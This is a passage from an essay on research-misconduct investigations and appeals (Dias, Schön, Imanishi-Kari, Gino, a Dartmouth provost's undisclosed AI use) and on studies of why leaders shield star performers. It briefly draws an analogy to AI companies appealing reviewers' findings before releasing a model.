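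Undark's *A Potential Triumph in Physics, Dogged by Accusation and Doubt* (2023) traces the objections. Jorge Hirsch, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, thought the drop in resistance looked impossibly abrupt and asked for the raw data. Dias and his colleagues refused for more than a year, saying that releasing it would undercut their pending patents. When they published the data in November 2021, Hirsch and Dirk van der Marel of the University of Geneva found tiny jumps in the magnetic measurements, nearly all the same height. To them it looked as if someone had taken a gentler curve, cut it into segments and shifted each one by hand. Dias and his main collaborator, Ashkan Salamat, replied that the jumps came from a legitimate way of subtracting background noise and that their critics did not understand the method.

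A university administrator had some excuse for discounting Hirsch, who doubted that any compound of this type could be a superconductor, even those that other laboratories had confirmed. A fellow physicist said Hirsch's past warnings had sometimes been right and sometimes wrong. But researchers who firmly believed that these materials could be superconductors also could not see how noise subtraction would produce the jumps. *Nature* retracted the paper in September 2022 because of how the team had processed its data. All nine authors opposed the retraction.

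Rochester held three inquiries. *Superconductivity ‘damaged’ as researchers look to move on from retractions* (Banks, 2023) reports that two concerned the 2020 paper and ended in May 2022. The university held the third after the retraction. It announced that none had found evidence of misconduct but did not release full details.

The university's one public explanation was that *Nature*'s account of the retraction "does not raise concerns of scientific misconduct". If the post-retraction inquiry examined only whether that account raised such concerns, it was very narrow. Journals retract papers because readers can no longer rely on them, and editors often avoid assigning blame, so their wording is poor evidence of whether anyone faked the data.

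Rochester had cleared Dias three times without opening a full investigation. Monroe County Supreme Court's *Notice of Entry* (2024), a New York trial court's ruling in a case that Dias later brought, sets out the four stages of the university's misconduct policy: allegation, inquiry, investigation, and adjudication. The *Wall Street Journal*, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Superconductor Scientist Engaged in Research Misconduct, Probe Finds*, called the three early rounds preliminary reviews that had not found enough evidence to go further.

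None of the three inquiries interviewed the graduate students who doubted the data. Inside Higher Ed reported this in a summary of an investigation by *Nature*'s news team, which is separate from the editors who handle the journal's papers. The reporters found that students had repeatedly raised concerns about the research and that Rochester officials had given them little attention.

Physicists could have argued about noise subtraction indefinitely, because Dias had an explanation for the pattern and his critics rejected it. A student in the laboratory might have known whether anyone took the measurements. The students could not have settled everything, since Dias had shut them out of key parts of the work, but an inquiry that learned this would have had an obvious reason to ask why.

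Students in this position also have a lot to lose. Rochester Beacon's *Journal retracts second article led by UR physicist* (2023) reported that when Dias's co-authors turned against a later paper, his side pointed out that some of them had based their PhD theses on its findings. His side meant this to cast doubt on the complaints, but it is also a reason to take them seriously, because those co-authors were attacking work on which their own degrees depended. People with this much at stake may take a long time to come forward, which would delay any inquiry that waits for them.

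### The National Science Foundation orders an investigation

In March 2023 Dias published another paper in *Nature*, claiming superconductivity at about 21°C in a compound of lutetium, hydrogen and nitrogen, at much lower pressure than before. That same month the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that had funded his research, notified Rochester of complaints of misconduct and directed the university to investigate.

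The NSF left the investigation to Rochester, which recruited experts from outside the university. *Misconduct in studies on superconducting materials costs researcher his job* (2025), an article in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, describes them as a panel of three physicists. The Hindu reported that they examined 16 allegations over ten months and finished on 8 February 2024, so they began within weeks of the NSF's instruction. Students said they were interviewed this time.

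| Round | Who ran it | Remit | Evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two inquiries, completed May 2022 | The university, which gave no details of the reviewers at the time | The 2020 *Nature* paper | Largely undisclosed; no interviews with the doubting students | No evidence of misconduct |
| One inquiry, after September 2022 | The university, again without details | The retraction of the 2020 paper | Largely undisclosed; no interviews with the doubting students | No evidence of misconduct |
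| Investigation, completed February 2024 | Three outside physicists whom the university recruited on the NSF's instruction | 16 allegations covering several studies | Included interviews with students | Fabrication, falsification and plagiarism |

While the panel worked, the case against Dias grew elsewhere. *Physical Review Letters* asked four independent experts about a different paper of his, on manganese disulphide. They reported "serious doubts" about the origin of three of its resistance curves, and the journal retracted it in August 2023 with the agreement of every author except Dias. Eight of the lutetium paper's 11 authors then asked *Nature* to retract it and said that Dias had not acted in good faith. Dias denied misconduct and stood by the results. A group led by Russell Hemley at the University of Illinois Chicago had provided some outside support by measuring similar behaviour,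 though in samples that Dias's team had prepared. *Nature* retracted the paper in November. By June 2024, journals had retracted five of Dias's papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Superconductor researcher loses fifth paper* (2024).

The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, a private charity that also funded the project, ended its $1.6 million grant in late 2023 without waiting for the panel. Rochester refunded all but the roughly $285,000 already spent.

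The panel found that Dias had committed misconduct. It concluded that he had "repeatedly lied" about data while *Nature* was reviewing one of his papers, and it described "profuse manipulations" of data.

### How the report became public

In March 2024 a university spokesperson confirmed that the committee had found misconduct. The 124-page report was confidential and might have stayed that way if Dias had not sued.

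He had first sued in December 2023, while the panel was still working, and he sued again after it finished. He argued that the committee was biased, had conflicts of interest and was improperly formed. He also said the university had shown that it had already decided he was guilty by removing his students before the panel reached a conclusion. He wanted the court to stop the university from acting against him until an unbiased committee had reviewed the allegations.

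*Nature*'s reporters found the report in the court file, so Dias's lawsuit to block the consequences of the finding let outsiders read the evidence for it. A report becomes public this way only if the accused scientist sues rather than resigning quietly.

On 19 April 2024 Justice Joseph Waldorf dismissed the case as premature. He wrote that the misconduct findings were final but that the university had not yet decided on a penalty. He did not rule on whether the committee was biased.

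Rochester's provost had recommended dismissing Dias. A faculty committee had to hear the case and advise the president, Sarah Mangelsdorf. The Board of Trustees would make the final decision if she favoured dismissal. In August 2024 Mangelsdorf asked the trustees to end his employment immediately. That November the university confirmed that he no longer worked there but did not say whether it had fired him or agreed terms for his departure. His contract would have run out at the end of that academic year.

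### What a binding rule would have changed

Rochester already had a rule that made some findings binding. Its faculty handbook required the committee that heard Dias's case to "accept the results of University investigations" as the factual basis for its advice. The finding therefore bound the committee as to fact, though not as to action. Dias could argue about his punishment, but the committee could not decide that the data were genuine.

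The rule had no effect during the three early inquiries because none of them led to an investigation whose results anyone had to accept. For the same reason, a stricter rule that also bound the president and the trustees would have made no difference.

A binding rule would not have helped much in Copenhagen either. The professors refused Penkowa's first dissertation, and the faculty followed their verdict in that she never received a degree for it. But the professors also suspected that she had invented experiments, and the faculty settled for a second opinion on how serious that suspicion was.

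A rule that binds leaders to findings therefore does little if the same leaders decide what reviewers may examine, who the reviewers are and which witnesses they hear. Using that control to prevent an adverse finding is a form of override, and it is harder to detect than an open rejection. At Rochester, critics had no adverse report from 2022 to point to, and it was reporters who established that nobody had interviewed the students who had doubts.

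Someone has to make these choices. A university cannot open a full investigation every time a persistent critic demands one, and a preliminary inquiry can clear an innocent scientist in a few weeks. Reviewers sometimes have conflicts that justify replacing them. The problem arises when the people making the choices would suffer from an adverse finding. The NSF took one choice away from Rochester by insisting on an investigation, but it let the university pick the panel, and Dias attacked that choice. His complaint deserves some weight whatever he did, because the more binding a finding is, the more the accused needs to know that someone fair chose the investigators.

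These two cases can't show how often such control hides misconduct. They are well known because the misconduct eventually came out, and a narrow inquiry that rightly cleared someone would attract no attention. The cases also can't show which safeguard matters most, because the reviewers, the range of allegations and the witnesses all changed between Rochester's early inquiries and its investigation, and a federal funder was by then waiting for the answer. Interviewing the students was probably the easiest of these changes, and Rochester could have done it in 2022 without anyone's permission.

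## Findings that held and a finding reversed on appeal

Karolinska, Copenhagen and Rochester are poor evidence about what prevents an override, because in all three cases an adverse finding did not hold or was never made. For example, each university had a say in who reviewed its star scientist. That might be why the reviews went wrong, or it might be equally true of institutions that accept adverse findings about their stars. To tell the difference, we need cases in which an adverse finding held.

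Leaders at Bell Labs, Dartmouth College and Harvard University accepted findings against prominent people. But an appeals board cleared the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari after federal investigators had found her guilty, which is a reason not to make every finding final.

### Bell Labs investigates its star

Jan Hendrik Schön joined Bell Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lucent Technologies, in 1997. Within four years he and his colleagues had reported single-molecule transistors and materials that could be switched into superconductors. Paul McEuen, a physicist at Cornell University, told *Science News* that he had thought it was the best work he had seen in his career. But McEuen and many others could not reproduce the results.

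At first, the managers at Bell Labs were as forgiving as Karolinska's vice-chancellor. They learned of problems with Schön's work in autumn 2001 and blamed sloppiness and poor record-keeping, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002). In spring 2002, physicists inside and outside the company noticed that graphs in different papers looked suspiciously alike. Salon (2002) reported that Schön called the duplicates a clerical error. In late May, Bell Labs appointed a committee to investigate.

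Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University chaired the committee. The other members were Supriyo Datta of Purdue University; Herbert Kroemer of the University of California, Santa Barbara; Herwig Kogelnik of Bell Labs; and Donald Monroe of Agere Systems, a company spun off from Lucent. The committee was formally less independent than the panel of outside physicists that later investigated Ranga Dias at Rochester, because Bell Labs chose all five members and employed one of them.

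The committee had a broad remit. Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) explain in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* that they were to examine the validity of the data and the scientific method as well as possible misconduct. They spent the first weeks gathering allegations, including new ones that emerged. By 20 June they had complaints about 25 papers with 20 co-authors, from which they chose 24 allegations to examine in detail. At Rochester, by contrast, the early inquiries covered a single paper and its retraction.

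Schön had deleted almost all his raw data, reportedly because his computer was short of memory, and he had no working devices left to test. But the committee found electronic drafts of his papers that still contained the numbers behind many of the graphs. One paper showed the electrical resistance of a plastic called polythiophene at several densities of electric charge. Except at a single point, one curve matched another multiplied by 3.96. Schön agreed that the data were invalid but could not explain where they had come from.

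The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations. Six others were troubling but lacked compelling evidence, and two had no clear connection to a publication. The committee cleared every co-author of misconduct but left open whether one had supervised the work responsibly enough. It did not rule on whether Schön had ever observed the effects he reported, because without data or devices nobody could check. This made the finding harder to attack, because even if the effects were real, as Schön continued to insist, he had still presented one set of measurements as two.

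The investigation took four months. Bell Labs published the 127-page report, with Schön's response in an appendix, on 25 September 2002 and fired him the same day (Durrani, 2002, *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct*). Bell Labs also withdrew six US patent applications based on the work.

The committee's conclusions were only advisory, but the company accepted them, probably in part because anyone with access to a library could see the duplicated graphs. Bell Labs had also promised to publish the report, so a manager who wanted to clear Schön would have had to explain the matching curves to physicists who had already compared them. At Karolinska, by contrast, outsiders could not check Anders Hamsten's claim that new medical records had changed the case. Lucent may also have found it easier to let its star researcher go because it earned its money from telecommunications equipment, not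 from research papers and grants.

### Dartmouth and its provost

In August 2026 Santiago Schnell, the provost (chief academic officer) of Dartmouth College, published a column in *The Washington Post* about students using AI to cheat. The news outlet Semafor ran newspaper columns through AI-detection software, which classed his as entirely machine-written. Schnell replied that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments but that the thinking was his own. The student newspaper then tested his other recent writing, with similar results. It also tested an email he sent in his defence, which the software flagged as AI-written, according to ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026).

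On 25 September Dartmouth's president, Sian Beilock, announced a review by an advisory committee. She asked it whether Schnell had followed his publishers' rules on AI, how he had used AI, whether he had been honest about it and whether he had broken college policy. David Kotz, a computer scientist and former provost, chaired the committee. The other members were the computer scientist Hany Farid, the novelist Peter Orner, the linguist Lindsay Whaley and Odette Harris, a Stanford neurosurgeon and Dartmouth trustee. All five had ties to the college, though Beilock called the committee independent.

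The committee reported on 27 October. Dartmouth's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) relied on Schnell's emails and the logs of his conversations with Claude, an AI model he used through a college account, rather than on AI detectors, which can mistake human writing for a machine's. For a paper in the journal *ChemSystemsChem*, he had asked Claude to correct the manuscript, fix computer code and produce figures. The journal required authors to disclose such help, and he had not. Schnell said he had relied on instructions from before 2025, when the publisher had no such rule, but the committee found the rule dated from at least 2023. During the review, he disclosed his use of ChatGPT to the journal but did not mention Claude.

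The committee also found that he had broken *The Washington Post*'s disclosure policy, had not been forthcoming about his use of AI and had fallen short of three sets of Dartmouth standards.

The committee had less than a month to examine at least 30 publications, so it concentrated on those where the publisher had a relevant rule, records showed AI use, and the disclosure was missing or incomplete. That was a sensible way to find violations, but it gives little basis for estimating how often Schnell broke the rules. He handed over his college laptop but not the logs from his personal AI accounts, and he did not meet with the committee when asked. The committee acknowledged that he might have information that would have changed its findings.

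The review was not conducted under the college's disciplinary procedures, and it recommended no penalty. Even so, Schnell was gone the next day. In Dartmouth's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026), Beilock published the report and announced that he had resigned and was leaving the college, which she called "his decision".

Because the report and the resignation came out together, public reaction to the report can't have forced him out, though the prospect of publication might have. But the public controversy was already two months old, and it concerned a senior academic who had apparently used AI to write about AI cheating. Beilock also had reasons to want the matter settled. She had ordered the review publicly and said she expected the highest standards of senior leaders, and Dartmouth was about to open a conference on AI called "What Must Remain Human?". A president can also replace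 a provost more easily than a university can replace a star scientist's grants and fame. The controversy and the president's position therefore probably mattered more than publication, though one case can't separate their effects. The Dartmouth case is weak evidence that an advisory finding will hold when the leader wants to keep the person it condemns.

Hendershott (2026), in *Dartmouth Sacrifices Its Provost to the AI Panic*, argued that Dartmouth had made Schnell a scapegoat after promoting AI for years, and that polishing prose with AI is very different from outsourcing one's thinking. That is a fair objection to a rule against all AI editing, but a less convincing defence of someone who, on the committee's evidence, gave a journal an incomplete account of what he had done.

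### Harvard revokes a professor's tenure

Harvard's case against Francesca Gino, a professor at its business school, took much longer. In 2021 the school received allegations of fabricated data in at least four of her studies. After its investigation found misconduct, the dean, Srikant Datar, put her on leave for two years, took away her named professorship and required her to ask journals to retract papers. Gino denied the allegations and sued Harvard in August 2023. After a further hearing, the university revoked her tenure in May 2025 under a rule that allows this for "grave misconduct or neglect of duty".

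On 2 November 2026 a federal judge, Myong Joun, rejected all eight of Gino's claims without a trial. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that he ruled Harvard had substantial evidence for its decision at the time. He upheld both the dean's sanctions and the university's power to revoke her tenure. He thought the way the school adopted a new misconduct policy just as it began looking into her work deserved scrutiny, but he found no proof that the school had adopted it to target her.

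Joun stressed that he was not deciding whether Gino had committed misconduct. Later that month, she asked him to reconsider her claim that Harvard had broken her employment contract. Her lawyers argue that he should have reviewed the grounds for dismissal independently, since nothing in her contract required him to defer to Harvard. *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling in Harvard's Favour* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) also describes two objections to the finding itself. Three of the four papers were older than the six-year limit in Harvard's misconduct policy, but the university's research integrity officer counted them as timely because Gino had cited them more recently. Gino says that for the fourth, Harvard relied on a timeline of computer files that its own forensic expert disagreed with.

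Harvard is suing Gino for defamation and claims that she gave it a falsified dataset to rebut the charges. It has also asked the court to penalise her for allegedly destroying evidence. The court has not ruled on either matter or entered a final judgment.

Harvard's leaders accepted the finding and defended it for years, but that doesn't show it was correct. Neither does Joun's ruling, which left the question open. A lawsuit can help by making a confidential report public, as Dias's did at Rochester. But a court that decides only whether a university had good enough grounds to act does not provide a full appeal on the facts.

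### Federal investigators and Imanishi-Kari

Imanishi-Kari did get a full appeal. In 1986 she and five co-authors, including the Nobel Prize winner David Baltimore, published a paper in the journal *Cell*. They reported that mice given an antibody gene from another strain produced many antibodies that resembled the inserted gene's product but came from the mice's own genes. This suggested that the inserted gene had changed how the immune system used its existing genes. Imanishi-Kari was mainly responsible for the tests that identified the antibodies.

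That May, Margot O'Toole, a postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found 17 notebook pages that seemed to conflict with the paper. Scientists at Tufts University and MIT looked into O'Toole's concerns and concluded that the dispute was an ordinary scientific disagreement. A panel of three scientists for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) found errors that needed correcting but no misconduct.

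A congressional subcommittee then held hearings and asked the US Secret Service, whose document examiners usually work on things like counterfeit money and false identity papers, to analyse the laboratory notebooks. The NIH reopened its investigation in 1989. ORI, the federal misconduct office, later took over the case and found in October 1994 that Imanishi-Kari had deliberately fabricated and falsified data. The government proposed to bar her from federal grants and contracts for ten years, according to HHS's *Departmental Appeals Board Rules on Misconduct Case* (1996).

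ORI brought 19 charges against her. It accused her of overstating how well a chemical used to distinguish two types of antibody had worked, and of inventing results to support the paper after people had questioned it. Other charges concerned a published correction and two grant applications. ORI argued that she had not produced at least a third of one notebook at the time she claimed.

Imanishi-Kari appealed to the Departmental Appeals Board, which is in the same government department as ORI but separate from it. Two board members and Julius Youngner, a virologist and immunologist from the University of Pittsburgh, heard the case. They considered the evidence afresh rather than reviewing whether ORI had acted reasonably, and ORI had to prove its charges again.

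ORI already had the notebooks and the forensic reports. The panel added a 28-day hearing at which both sides called witnesses. This was Imanishi-Kari's first chance to cross-examine the witnesses against her and to test the expert opinions behind the charges, according to the Departmental Appeals Board's decision, *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996). The panel also went through more than 70 original notebooks and heard from people who knew how the laboratory had worked.

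Much of the dispute was about the paper tapes on which the laboratory's radiation counters printed their readings. Researchers pasted these tapes into notebooks. The Secret Service believed that some of Imanishi-Kari's tapes and pages were not produced on the dates written on them. ORI added a statistical argument that some of her numbers were invented, but the panel rejected both claims.

| ORI's evidence | Why the panel rejected it |
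| --- | --- |
| Some of her tapes dated 1985 were greenish, but no other researcher's notebook contained green tape dated after January 1984. | The Secret Service had only about 60 notebooks. Researchers often took theirs when they left MIT, and many threw tapes away. The laboratory could also have been using up old stock. |
| The ink on her tapes did not match the ink on other researchers' tapes from the same period. | The tapes may have come from different printers. A building manager testified that he replaced broken printers three or four times a year without keeping a record. |
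| She appeared to have written some pages dated 1984 in 1986. | She often organised results long after an experiment, so a page written in 1986 could contain genuine data from 1984. |
| Statistical patterns in some of her numbers suggested that she had made them up. | ORI had not shown what genuine numbers from these experiments should look like. One of its own statisticians would not infer fabrication from the statistics alone. |

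The Secret Service examiners also wrongly thought that Imanishi-Kari had filled in the notebook in chronological order as she worked. She kept loose tapes and notes in folders and around her office, and put them into a binder in 1988 so that investigators could follow them. The examiners had avoided learning about the science to stay objective, so they didn't know that she cut up tapes and mixed dates because she needed to compare results from different experiments. Keeping reviewers away from the people they are judging can prevent bias, but here it also kept them from hearing an innocent explanation.

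The examiners admitted that no single test proved fabrication, but argued that the tests were convincing together. The panel disagreed. Weak clues can add up to a strong case if they are independent, as when several strangers separately identify the same suspect. But several of these clues depended on the same mistaken idea about the notebook, so finding more of them did little to strengthen the case.

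ORI also could not offer a convincing motive for many of the alleged fabrications. Most of the disputed data never appeared in the paper. If the chemical had worked as badly as ORI said, it would have made the paper's surprising result look weaker than it was, so Imanishi-Kari had no obvious reason to hide the problem. She had also hired O'Toole to extend the research and given her access to a notebook containing much of the problematic data, which would be odd for a forger to do.

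On 21 June 1996 the panel ruled that ORI had not proved any of its charges and recommended against the ten-year ban. But it called the paper "rife with errors of all sorts" and acknowledged that no hearing can completely rule out wrongdoing. Critics questioned whether the panel was qualified. Ehrlich, in *Imanishi-Kari's Appeal*, a letter to *The Scientist*, pointed out that two of its three members were lawyers from the department. This is less of a problem because much of the case concerned documents and the reliability of witnesses, which lawyers are trained to assess, and because the panel largely agreed with the NIH's three scientists on the main scientific questions.

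### Why a binding finding needs an appeal

ORI had the independence that many university committees lack, since it did not work for MIT or Tufts and had no star scientist to protect. Yet the scientists at those universities, some of them friendly with Imanishi-Kari, came closer to the panel's conclusion than ORI did. Independent reviewers are less likely to clear someone out of loyalty, but they can still misunderstand the evidence or become too attached to a theory. Congressional pressure may also have made it harder for investigators to drop the case.

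If ORI's finding had been binding with no appeal, Imanishi-Kari would probably have lost ten years of federal funding on evidence that was discredited once her lawyers could question it. This is the best argument for letting someone reject a reviewer's finding, but it doesn't justify giving that power to the institution's leader. Hamsten's complaint about missing records was a reasonable ground for an appeal, but someone else should have ruled on it. If the leader whom a finding would harm also decides whether it is mistaken, the finding is only advisory, even if the rules call it binding.

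A binding finding therefore needs an appeal to someone the leader does not control. That person or body should be able to re-examine the evidence and hear from both the reviewer and whoever disputes the finding. Sweden now sends such disputes to its courts. In Imanishi-Kari's case, the official responsible for the ban could reject the panel's findings of fact only if they were arbitrary or clearly wrong. The official still had the final say on the ban, but could not simply prefer ORI's version of events.

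An appeal's strength as a check also depends on its form. An older guide, HHS's *Appeals to DAB*, describes hearings before a judge and two scientists, with cross-examination. In the Departmental Appeals Board's *Office of Research Integrity, DAB CR6690* (2025), a judge sided with ORI against the scientist Ariel Fernandez without a full hearing, after finding the important facts undisputed. The ruling was only a recommendation to a senior health official in the same department, which makes this kind of appeal a weaker check than the one Imanishi-Kari had.

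Appeals are also slow. Imanishi-Kari waited 20 months for a decision after ORI's finding. An AI company with a model ready to launch would want one within weeks, which would leave less time to test the evidence. It might also ask to release the model during the appeal. Holding off on punishing a scientist during an appeal is cautious, but letting a company release a model that reviewers consider dangerous is not, because the company could lose the appeal after the model was already out.

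## Why leaders protect star performers

Karolinska's vice-chancellor cleared Paolo Macchiarini, while Bell Labs fired Jan Hendrik Schön. Cases like these can suggest why leaders protect stars, but not how often they do. Researchers have studied the question more systematically among scientists, financial advisers and ordinary managers. Most of this research doesn't involve a leader rejecting a formal finding, so it bears on overrides only indirectly.

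### How other scientists treat a famous name

When a journal retracts a paper, other scientists may start to distrust its authors and cite their earlier work less. In *The Career Effects of Scandal* (2017), Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger compared scientists who had retracted papers with similar scientists who had none. Citations to the first group's earlier papers fell by about 10 per cent on average. Eminent scientists lost more than lesser-known ones when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct, but eminence made no difference when it involved an honest mistake.

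Jin, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, also studied retractions, but they compared co-authors of the same paper. Their working paper reports that eminent co-authors lost few citations, while less eminent ones lost many, especially if they had worked with someone famous. These results may be compatible with the first study. Readers of a retraction often don't know which author was at fault and may assume it was a junior one. A misconduct finding usually names the person responsible, so that assumption is harder to make.

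Junior authors may also suffer in other ways. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) found that authors often stop publishing after a retraction, particularly if they have little experience.

Scientists don't always go easy on a famous colleague, and in cases of fraud they seem to be harsher. But scientists usually lose nothing when they stop citing a disgraced star, while a university president who drops one may lose grants, donors and publicity.

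### Money and standing

American finance is a good place to look for leniency inside companies because the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, publishes advisers' disciplinary records. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) covers about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. Seven per cent had a record of misconduct, defined as regulatory offences, criminal offences and disputes that ended in the customer's favour. About half of those who committed misconduct in a given year had lost or left their jobs by the next, compared with 19 per cent of other advisers. Departures were more likely when the damages were larger.

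Those figures are evidence against the idea that companies usually ignore misconduct. But they are averages, so companies could still be treating their best earners more leniently.

Honda (2025), in *Career Incentives, Risk-Taking, and Sorting Dynamics*, matched the FINRA records of about 1.3 million advisers from 2000 to 2018 with the annual list of top advisers in *Barron's*, a financial magazine. He then compared top advisers with others at the same firm, in the same place and year, who had similar licences and experience. Before they made the list, the top advisers had faced customer disputes at up to seven times the usual rate. Yet disciplinary action hurt their careers less than other advisers'.

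This is the most direct evidence of leniency towards stars in real workplaces, but it has two weaknesses. The higher dispute rate may partly reflect how much money top advisers manage, since customers with more at stake have more reason to complain. Honda also counted anyone who ever made the magazine's list as a top adviser, but someone whose career ended after an early offence could never make it, and the magazine considers compliance records when choosing whom to list. Some of the apparent leniency may therefore come from leaving out promising advisers whom firms did punish.

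Experiments avoid this problem by showing managers the same offence and changing only the offender. For *Star Employee Occupational Fraud* (2018), Justice, Cohen and Hermanson recruited online 119 people with management experience. Each played a manager who discovers that Chris, a team leader, has bought jewellery on a company credit card. Half read that Chris was a star whose work had substantially raised the manager's bonus for five years. The rest read that Chris was an average employee who had not directly affected the bonus. The purchase cost either $500 or $5,000.

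Participants predicted what most managers they had worked with would do, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 100 (dismissal). The average answer was 69 for the star and 78 for the average employee. They also rated how likely those managers were to tolerate the theft, with average ratings of 31 for the star and 20 for the average employee. The differences are modest, and even the star could expect serious discipline. Participants expected harsher discipline for both employees when the theft was bigger, but there was no sign that this closed the gap between them.

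When participants said what they would do themselves, the star's advantage disappeared. Justice and colleagues think people were presenting themselves as fairer than they are. Participants claimed to be stricter than other managers only when Chris was a star, which supports this explanation. If they just had a low opinion of other managers, the same gap should have appeared for the average employee. Still, the main result measures what people expect their colleagues to do, which is weaker evidence than what those colleagues do.

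The experiment also can't separate the company's interest from the manager's, because the star was good for both. *Talent Hoarding in Organizations* (2022), a study of a firm with more than 30,000 white-collar and management staff in Germany, found that most managers saw a conflict of interest in developing talented workers, who might then leave the team. The two interests can diverge when a manager's rewards depend on the team's results, because the manager can then have a reason to keep someone even if the company would do better without them.

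Company rules may do little to stop managers from favouring star performers. Bellizzi and Hasty (2003), in *Supervising Unethical Sales Force Behavior*, tried several ways to get managers to punish top and poor salespeople equally for the same conduct. They told participants that company policy forbade the behaviour, described it as a repeated pattern, trained them on equal treatment and, in the last experiment, specified the penalty. Participants still treated top sellers more leniently every time. A prescribed penalty is supposed to be binding, but here the manager responsible for applying it also benefited from the sales.

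Prestige is harder to measure than money. The top advisers in Honda's study had both prestige and wealthy clients, so his results can't show which protected them. The evidence that leaders protect stars for the prestige they bring comes mostly from single cases, such as Karolinska's.

### Earlier endorsements and the benefit of the doubt

A leader who has publicly backed someone may find it embarrassing to admit a mistake. Anders Hamsten had wanted a permanent professorship for Macchiarini before he had to judge whether Macchiarini had committed misconduct. Psychologists call the tendency to keep supporting a failing choice *escalation of commitment*, but none of the workplace studies here isolates its effect on misconduct decisions. To isolate it, researchers would have to compare leaders who promoted the accused with leaders who inherited them. The claim that Hamsten's earlier support influenced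 his verdict is so far an inference from one case.

Better evidence suggests that punishment depends partly on who decides it. In a separate paper on financial advisers, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) found that women were 20 per cent more likely than men to lose their jobs after misconduct, although their misconduct cost 20 per cent less. Differences in productivity did not explain the gap, which was smaller at firms with more female executives. The study was about gender rather than star performance, but it shows that managers can punish similar offences differently depending on who committed them.

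Sandy Hershcovis, who studies workplace behaviour at the University of Calgary, told HRD that leaders often play down or justify misconduct by someone highly valuable. She said such people have "idiosyncrasy credits", a stock of goodwill that gives them some latitude.

Quade, Greenbaum and Petrenko (2016), in *I don't want to be near you, unless…*, predicted that unethical behaviour would cause conflict with colleagues, who would then shut the offender out, and that good performance would weaken this reaction. Their three workplace surveys supported these predictions. According to Eckert (2016), in *Supervisors, coworkers tolerate unethical behavior when production is good*, the surveys covered 1,040 people, including more than 300 pairs of supervisors and employees, and the pattern held regardless of the organisation's ethical culture.

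Being left out by colleagues is not a formal penalty, however, and the surveys can't show that people doubted the accusations against high performers. People may have believed the accusations and decided that the high performer was worth the trouble. In the experiment by Justice and colleagues, every participant knew that Chris had made the purchase, yet participants still expected other managers to go easier on the star. If real managers behave like this, forcing leaders to accept a finding of fact would remove one excuse for leniency but not the motive for it.

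A good record can be a legitimate reason to doubt an accusation. Someone with 20 years of sound work is probably less likely to have faked a result than someone with a history of faking them, and ignoring that would be odd for a leader. But a successful person may not have a clean record. Honda's future stars had more disputes than their peers, and Schön was a star because of results he had partly made up.

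### Costs now and costs later

A leader who punishes a star performer loses the income that person brings in, has to find a replacement and may face awkward questions about having hired the star. These problems come straight away, whereas the harm from leniency often comes later and may fall on other people.

*Toxic Workers* (Housman and Minor, 2015) estimated the cost of harmful employees using data on more than 50,000 workers at 11 firms. According to HR Dive, the paper estimated that avoiding a toxic worker saved a firm $12,489, while hiring a superstar (someone in the top 1 per cent for productivity) was worth $5,303. The toxic workers were unusually productive, which helps explain why a manager might want to keep one. They finished tasks faster but did not do them better, according to Palmquist's *One Bad Apple Spoils the Company*.

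Those dollar figures don't apply to a star surgeon, because the workers studied were in hourly, front-line jobs, where replacing someone is fairly easy. According to Entrepreneur, Housman and Minor counted workers as toxic if their employers had fired them for breaking company rules. The study therefore does not measure how often managers protect productive offenders, because anyone a manager saved from being fired would not have counted as toxic.

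Leniency toward a star can also make managers more lenient toward later offenders who aren't stars. In a second experiment, Justice and colleagues asked 108 other managers to deal with fraud by an average employee. The managers were more lenient if they had read that a star had previously got away with something similar.

Honest staff may leave as well. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) reports that honest financial advisers are more likely to quit after misconduct at their firm rises, and that they move to less tolerant firms. Others stay and resent the leniency. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The limits of leniency* describes research by Marie Mitchell and colleagues in which employees who saw a leader let misconduct slide thought this was unfair and reacted badly. So leniency is not always the easy option, though a leader may not connect a resignation with a lenient decision made a year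 earlier.

Some costs of an employee's misconduct never reach the leader, because the employee leaves for another firm and its customers face the risk instead. Egan and colleagues found that 44 per cent of financial advisers who lost their jobs after misconduct had new ones in the industry within a year, often at firms with more offenders on staff.

Together, these studies provide decent evidence that misconduct causes delayed harm. The claim that leaders are lenient because the harm is delayed is still an inference. A direct test would have to vary how soon leaders face the consequences of their decision.

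### The weak position of people who complain

Leaders can also suppress a complaint by discouraging or discrediting the person who raised it. That person is often junior to the star and easier to replace, like the students at the University of Rochester who doubted Ranga Dias's data.

Much of the research on what happens to complainants concerns sexual harassment. Syracuse University's *New Research Shows 'Himpathy' Toward Perpetrators of Workplace Sexual Harassment* (2023) says that women who complain often face transfers, poor appraisals, job loss or ostracism. Men accused of harassment are less likely than their victims to resign or lose their jobs.

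Leaders may protect star performers partly because of how people see the complainant. In an experiment that the sociologist Chloe Grace Hart ran five times, with about 200 people each time, participants were less likely to recommend a woman for promotion if she had reported being harassed (*Women Still Face Retaliation for Reporting Sexual Harassment at Work*, Scientific American). A 2023 paper, summarised by the British Psychological Society, found that people can consider reporting sexual misconduct more offensive than the misconduct itself, and that sympathy for the perpetrator and anger at the victim can lead to unjust outcomes.

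Harassment complaints differ from complaints about data because they often depend on one person's word against another's, and attitudes to women affect how people judge them. These studies also don't test whether complainants fare worse when the accused is a star. They make it more plausible that retaliation against someone like Karl-Henrik Grinnemo reflects a general pattern, but the evidence for research misconduct is still mostly individual cases.

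### When the star is a model

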